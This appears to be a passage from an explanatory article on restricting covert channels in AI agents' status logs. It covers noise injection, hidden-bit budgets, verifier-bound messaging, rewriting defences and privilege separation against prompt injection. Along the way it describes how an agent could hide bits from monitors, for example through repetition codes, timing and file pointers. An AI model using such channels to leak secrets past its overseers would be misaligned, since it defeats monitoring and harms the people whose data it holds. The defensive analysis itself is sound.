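These controls considerably reduced the share of tasks an agent completed in tests with GPT-4o, a much older model than those in use in late 2026. The agent completed between 70% and 99% of tasks without the controls, depending on the area of work, and between 41% and 59% under the paper's most flexible system with its policies enforced. The tests were designed for prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in the data an agent reads, so the effect on the usefulness of a status log could be quite different.

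### Adding random errors

Software can also change some values at random before passing them on. If it flips a two-valued flag in 10% of reports, the most hidden information each report can carry falls from 1 bit to 0.53 bits, the same as for the earlier report that matched a coin nine times in ten. An agent can work around the noise by repeating itself. If it sends each hidden bit three times and the reader takes the majority value, the reader gets about 97% of the bits right.

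The flips do much more damage to the alarms. In the earlier example of 10,000 steps, 1% of them bad, the agent raised 80 real alarms and 198 false ones. After the flips, the reader receives 74 real alarms and about 1,148 false ones, so the share of alarms that are real falls from 29% to 6%. If every alarm stopped the task, more than 99% of 50-step runs with no bad steps would end early, even if the agent itself never raised a false alarm.

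Random flips therefore make sense only for a reader who doesn't act on individual alarms. A developer who wants to know how often agents raise alarms can correct for the flips. For example, an observed rate of 12.2% corresponds to an original rate of (0.122 − 0.1) / 0.8, or about 2.8%.

### A budget of hidden bits

A summary limits what a reader receives from one task, but an agent can spread a secret over many tasks. Metere's monitor addresses this with a rate limit. It keeps a capacity ledger, which gives each destination an allowance of hidden bits that refills at a fixed rate. A scanner estimates the most bits each message could hide, and the monitor subtracts that number from the allowance. When the allowance runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages.

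It is easy to calculate how many bits to count for a status report because the report comes from a fixed list. With a budget of 20 bits a day, a reader could receive one set of totals or ten reports of the worst status, but not one full log. All copies of an agent have to share one budget, since eight copies with separate budgets could send eight times as many bits.

*L3M* (2026), a system for running agents that extend and improve themselves, includes a design for a stricter limit. The design counts the full length of every outgoing message against a separate budget for each category of secret the agent holds, because any part of the message could carry any of them. If the agent knows customers' debts and addresses, a two-bit status report uses two bits of each budget. This gives a sound upper limit, since a message cannot reveal more bits than it contains. The limit fails if information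 can leave without being metered, so the designer also has to meter the timing of the reports or prevent it from carrying information.

The main drawback is that the account may be empty when the agent has something urgent to report. At step 31, the monitor would hold back "rule broken" along with everything else. A designer can exempt that value with little risk, because each use stops the task and attracts attention.

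### Verifier-bound communication

*Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents*, a preprint by a single author, Om Tailor, from March 2026, combines many of these changes. A small program called the verifier checks every message before it enters the log and rejects any message that fails one of the checks:

- The message follows the current version of the rules.
- It uses the public random numbers set for that step, so the sender cannot keep drawing until a convenient one comes up.
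- It links to the previous accepted message, which makes later changes to the log detectable.
- Its content fits the permitted fields and values.
- It is in the one accepted format.
- It comes with cryptographic evidence that software produced it from permitted information by the agreed procedure.

Under these conditions, the paper proves that

hidden information in the log ≤ sum over all steps of (latent part + declared residual).

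The latent part is the hidden information in the short internal representation that software turns into the message. In a status report, this would be the choice among the four values. The residual is an allowance the designer declares for channels the verifier doesn't fully close, such as timing and tool calls. The proof relies on the fact that a message cannot contain more information than the two sources that determine it.

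At a 2% error rate, the status values can leak at most 0.173 bits per step. If the designer declares another 0.1 bits per step for timing, the bound for 50 steps is 13.7 bits. But the proof depends on the declared figures being true maximums. If the agent can send one bit per step through timing, the real limit is almost 59 bits, and the verifier will not detect the discrepancy.

The bound can also be high when many messages are valid. A choice among M equally likely alternatives can carry at most log₂ M bits. The format checks don't reduce this limit, which only falls if a rule determines which valid message to send.

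In the strictest tests, which used fixed and repeatable conditions, a program that tried to recover the secret did no better than guessing, a decoder advantage of 0.0000. In tests with two small open models, the advantage was below 0.04 for summaries and group decisions but reached 0.345 for planning and negotiation, where many messages are acceptable. A search for effective codes raised the advantage to only 0.05, although the paper's worst-case estimate of leakage in that test was 2.6 bits.

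A comparison of simpler defences supports starting with the changes that are easiest to make. Unrestricted messages had an average decoder advantage of 0.315, and recording violations without blocking them made no difference. Restricting messages to fixed fields and values, without cryptographic proofs, cut the advantage to zero and produced the highest usefulness score, 0.90 compared with 0.71 for unrestricted messages. The paper argues that proofs give stronger assurance against attackers who adapt, but this comparison does not show an added benefit from them.

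Full proofs took a median of 27.5 seconds per message, which would add about 23 minutes to a 50-step task. When only about one message in six had a proof, the others took a median of 0.3 milliseconds. The verifier still checks those messages in other ways, but has no proof of how the sender produced them.

Proving that a language model ran correctly is slow. Rinberg and colleagues put the time at hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models on the scale of Llama 2. Even a full proof is of limited use for a status report, because the agent's own judgement decides which value to send. A model that learned to signal in training would pass such a proof, as it would pass Rinberg and colleagues' own check.

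### Why rewriting does not help with fixed values

A common defence for free text is to have another model rewrite each message. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023) notes that the rewriting model must be too weak to read the hidden content and carry it into the new version. In the loan summaries that Anwar and colleagues tested, rewriting could weaken codes based on wording but did little against codes based on meaning. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, found a similar difference when they hid bits in the kinds of reasoning steps a model took.

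In a status report, the agent sends the signal through its choice among the four meanings. A rewrite can remove the signal only by changing the meaning, which can make the report false, as random flips can.

Rewriting also did poorly in the comparison of simpler defences in *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents*, where it left an average decoder advantage of 0.241.

### Enough detail to help, too little to misuse

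Limiting what an agent can report may also remove information a helper needs. *Twin Agent* (2026) describes this problem in systems that separate an agent with access to untrusted data from one that can take important actions. When the first agent can send only restricted messages, it often can't convey enough information, so the system becomes less useful or developers must design a separate workflow for each task.

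In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) measured how performance changed when only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from fixed lists could pass between two agents. A shopping agent completed 22.4% of its tasks with the restriction and 21.8% without it, and a calendar agent completed 91% with it and 90% without it. But the share of software bugs that a bug-fixing agent fixed fell from 68.3% to 45.0%, because the restricted message left out much of the explanation in the bug report.

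The restrictions stopped prompt injection, as intended, but they also made the agents worse at fixing bugs and would not stop hidden signals. To point to a suspicious piece of code, the first agent sends a file number, one of eight roles, and the first and last lines. In a project with 1,000 files of 1,000 lines each, one pointer can carry about 32 bits, enough for half of a 64-bit encryption key.

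The status log has the same conflict on a smaller scale. A report that identifies which of 50 steps went wrong needs 50 possible values, or about 5.6 bits, and an agent could use those bits to send something else. If an auditor can check which step went wrong, the agent can no longer use most of those bits for hidden signals, and the helper still gets the same information. If nobody can check, the designer has to compare the size of the report with the size of the secret. Two bits per task are too few to leak an encryption key quickly, but enough to reveal whether one customer is in debt. Any useful report can carry a one-bit secret, so the designer has to keep such a secret from the agent or keep the report from anyone who could misuse it.
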